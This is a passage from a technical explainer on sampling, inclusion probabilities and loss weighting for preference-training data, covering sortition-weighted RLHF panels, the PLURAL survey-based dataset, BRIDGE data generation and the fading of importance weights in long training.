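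If a deterministic rule keeps 15 of the 210 carriers, a team can give each of them a weight of 14. The weighted sample represents all 210 accurately only if those 15 resemble the 195 rejected carriers in whatever matters for training. This is doubtful with k-center, which favours isolated examples. If the rule keeps no carriers, weighting cannot restore the attribute.

Repeating the rule with different random seeds doesn't fully solve the problem, because a pair that appears in none of 100 runs could have an inclusion probability of zero or one as high as 3%. Building known probabilities into the rule is better. For example, a team could score every pair for diversity, then give the top 1,000 a 55% chance of selection each and the other 9,000 a 5% chance. It would select about 1,000 pairs on average, with weights of 1.8 and 20 and an effective sample size of about 550. If all 210 carriers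 scored low, keeping only the top 1,000 would remove every one of them, while this draw would keep about 10, whose weights would add up to 210 on average. The team should record the probability of every pair, including the pairs it rejects. If the pipeline has several random steps, the team should multiply the probabilities from each step.

A simpler safeguard is a random reserve, set aside before any selection. Suppose the team draws 200 of the 10,000 pairs at random and lets its diversity rule choose 800 more from the rest. The reserve has about four carriers on average and a 1.4% chance of having none. On average, it also represents every attribute that nobody thought to list. The reserve must bypass deduplication and quality filters, except any the team would never waive, or it will lose whatever they remove. Each reserve pair has a weight of 50 for estimating the pool, regardless of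 what the diversity rule selects later. The team can train on part of the reserve and keep the rest for testing.

Weighting a combined set to match the pool's proportions can undo most of the selection. Suppose the rule chooses 800 pairs from a pool of 10,000, and the team then draws 200 at random from the remaining 9,200. Each chosen pair has a weight of 1, and each random pair has a weight of 46 because it represents 46 of the remaining pairs. In a weighted loss, the 800 chosen pairs would account for only 8% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 236. The team therefore has to decide whether it wants the pool's proportions before it applies the weights.

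### The pool's proportions or better ones

If deduplication keeps one pair at random from a group of 20 near-duplicates, that pair's design weight is 20. Applying the weight restores the correct count if the group held separate requests from 20 people, but if it held 20 copies of a template, the weight brings back the redundancy that the team wanted to remove.

Changing the pool's proportions can also train a better model. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) compared ways to divide training examples among subjects or source datasets in two instruction collections. Proportions chosen to reduce validation loss did better than the original ones. This supports departing from the pool's proportions, but the aim was to reduce average loss on those collections, not to represent a population.

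Suppose the team wants carriers to make up 5% of the weighted sample, as they do in the target population, instead of the pool's 2.1%. With the floor of 60 carriers, the team weights carriers by 0.83 and other pairs by 1.01, which leaves an effective size of 998. The equal-quota sample has only 15 carriers, so each needs a weight of 3.3 to reach the same 5%. Choosing the target before selection therefore keeps the later weights much closer to 1.

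Statistics alone can't determine which population the weighted data should represent. A company might weight its data to match its current users, but older people may be rare among them because the model works badly for them. Weighting to match everyone the model affects would include people who never use it. With either target, a small group might deserve more than its proportional share if errors affecting it are especially harmful.

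Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) avoids fixed proportions. As *TPO* (2026) explains for preference training, it minimises the loss under the worst mixture of group weights in an allowed set $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}}\;\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss for group $g$ and $q_g$ is its weight. This objective gives priority to the group with the highest loss, which is also a value choice and can have odd results. If a group's members split evenly between two responses, its logistic loss can't fall below 0.69, while a group whose members agree 95% of the time can reach 0.20. With no limit on the weights, training could concentrate on the divided group even after its loss has stopped falling.

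### Panels chosen by lottery

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* took US adults as its target population but used data from PRISM, whose raters live in many countries and don't match that population. The study set quotas for seven attributes, including age, religion and education. It then used an algorithm for selecting citizens' assemblies to create a lottery over 145-rater panels that met the quotas. The algorithm makes the lowest chance of any rater being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

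The Hard Panel method draws one panel and trains only on its members' judgments. The Soft Panel method keeps every rater with a positive inclusion probability and multiplies each one's average loss by that probability. Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters are older people, and a panel of 100 must include five of them. Each older rater then has an inclusion probability of 5/20, or 0.25, and each other rater has one of 95/980, or about 0.097. Multiplying by these probabilities gives older raters 5% of the total weight, as the quota requires. Horvitz–Thompson weighting, which divides by the probabilities after a panel is drawn, would return older raters to their original 2%.

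The study trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and tested it against a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on. GPT-5.2 ranked five models' answers to 3,000 questions, and a model scored 4 points for each first place and 0 for each last. The number of passes in the table follows from the dataset sizes and the fixed number of training steps.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes over the data | Average score |
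|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US subset | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | | | | 1.49 |

The Hard Panel model beat the unweighted model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0%. The ranking was the same for two smaller Llama models. On average over many panels, the two methods have the same training objective, so Hard Panel's large advantage is surprising.

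Repetition is a possible reason, because the models with fewer pairs trained on each one more times. The study shortened training for the two small datasets until the models' parameters had changed by about as much as with the full data. The order stayed the same, but the Hard Panel model still made about 12 passes through its data. A random panel of 145 raters with the same training would be a better control. The confidence intervals also account for variation in the rankings but not in which panel the lottery drew, and only 56 of the panel's members were in the US. The Soft Panel comparison is better controlled, because both models trained on the same pairs for the same number of passes, and it shows a small benefit.

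A retitled version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and calls the correction "useful but dataset-dependent". Hard Panel remained best on PRISM, but Soft Panel was more competitive when keeping only one panel meant discarding much higher-quality data.

### Starting from a representative survey

A team can also start from a survey that sampled the population carefully. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used a values survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. They chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries by proportional allocation over sex, four age bands and three levels of education. They settled on 100 by simulating 10,000 samples at each of several sizes and checking how closely each sample matched the weighted national distribution.

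Language models then turned the respondents' survey answers into about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt about a realistic dilemma, one response that fits the respondent's stated values and one that conflicts with them. Training a separate model for each of five countries reduced the error against an independent profile of that country's values by 15.7% to 27.7%. In a blind test, people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained models' answers more typical of their country's values 66% of the time, though the result for Brazil alone was not statistically significant.

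The allocation protects the three attributes it uses, but a group that makes up 2% of a country and is unrelated to them has about a 13% chance of being absent from the country's 100 respondents. The dataset also gives India and Iceland the same number of respondents, although India's population is several thousand times larger. Equal numbers are sensible for training separate national models, but anyone pooling the data for one global model would have to decide how much each country should count. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately preserve views they expect to be controversial, such as the belief that men have more right to jobs than women, and leave others to decide how a model should handle them.

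Representative data didn't produce equally varied models. After DPO, the national models retained about 18% of the variation between the countries' profiles, compared with 30% after training on example answers. This fits the amplification of majorities that Slocum and colleagues derived. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) also found that GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B favoured majority preferences and did poorly on minority ones when trained with DPO on conflicting judgments.

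### Generating examples for sparse regions

When a pool has too few examples to meet a floor, a team can collect more or generate them. Laitenberger, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Representations by Identifying and Generating Under-represented Data*, introduced BRIDGE, a method that does the latter for images. BRIDGE trains an encoder on an image collection, then uses it to score each image by its average squared distance to its 100 nearest neighbours. It chooses 500 spread-out images from between the 75th and 99th percentiles of that score and generates five variants of each with Stable Diffusion 3. It then trains the encoder on the enlarged collection and repeats the cycle.

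With BRIDGE, average accuracy on seven tasks rose by 2.4 to 10.6 points across five image collections, although BRIDGE also trained for about 1.5 times as many steps as the baselines. Leaving out the most isolated images was important, since selecting from that extreme tail gave an average accuracy of 34.3%, compared with 35.5% for uniform selection and 42.3% for BRIDGE. The tail contained damaged and incoherent images, which the generator may have been unable to vary faithfully.

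Like the encoder, the method misses rare attributes in dense regions. The 79-year-old runner's prompt has many close neighbours, so the method would score it as well represented. In the example pool, BRIDGE's band would contain most of the sparse pairs and about 500 dense ones. If carriers are evenly spread within each region, they make up about 1% of that band, so the generated data would lower the attribute's share.

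Generating preference pairs would raise further problems that generating images doesn't. A paraphrase of the older runner's prompt might omit the age. A new pair of responses also needs a new judgment, and if a language model supplies it, the judgment may reflect the model's assumptions about what older people want. Laitenberger and colleagues also warn that the generator adds its own biases. By their last cycle of generation, 34 to 45% of the images they chose to vary were themselves generated. A team could select the pairs to vary from labelled strata, so that the selection doesn't depend on an encoder that misses the attribute, and could ask people from the missing group to judge the results.

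### Whether weights survive long training

Loss weights can lose their effect on large neural networks that train for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected early predictions, but their effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. The same happened when they trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, though its predictions took over 100 passes to settle, and BERT is usually fine-tuned for only three or four.

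The effect of weighting fades because a network that can fit every training example doesn't have to trade one against another. Once it ranks every pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing the margins. For a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so a weight of 16 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 16, or about 2.8. That reduction matters when the margin is 1 but hardly at all when it is 100. Xu, Ye and Ruan explain this fading formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021), in terms of margins and the solutions that gradient descent tends to reach.

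Weights can still change how quickly a network learns about a minority. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training end at the same solution. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also describes weighting as having an early effect that later vanishes.

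Preference training is often short, so weights should still matter, as the small gain from Soft Panel suggests. PLURAL's models made one pass over their data, and the Soft Panel model made two. In a fine-tuning experiment in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), giving each group of text equal weight scored 0.950, compared with 0.905 for a competing method that behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. A more extreme weighting scored 0.970 on the same measure by nearly ignoring repetitive text, but the paper warns against interpreting that score without a second measure.

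Disagreement can make the effect of weights last longer, but only when people judge the same responses. When annotators split eight to two over the secular and spiritual responses, a reward model that reads only the text can't fit both sets of judgments. Doubling the weight of the two minority judgments lowers the best-fitting score difference between the responses from 1.39 to log(8/4), or 0.69, however long training continues. If every judgment concerns a different prompt, as in PRISM, a large enough model can memorise them all, and the effect of the weights can fade. Byrd and Lipton tested something similar by reversing 5% of the labels on their images, and the weights had little lasting effect.

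Penalising large parameters restored some of the loss weights' effect in their experiments, but how much depended on the strength of the penalty. Removing examples from one class changed the trained network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. This is a good reason to set the composition of a preference dataset before training instead of relying on large weights afterwards. Repeating a few carriers many times is unlikely to be a substitute, because repetition affects the loss in the same way as a weight. A team that uses weights can train one model with them and one without, then compare the two on held-out questions from carriers at several points in training.
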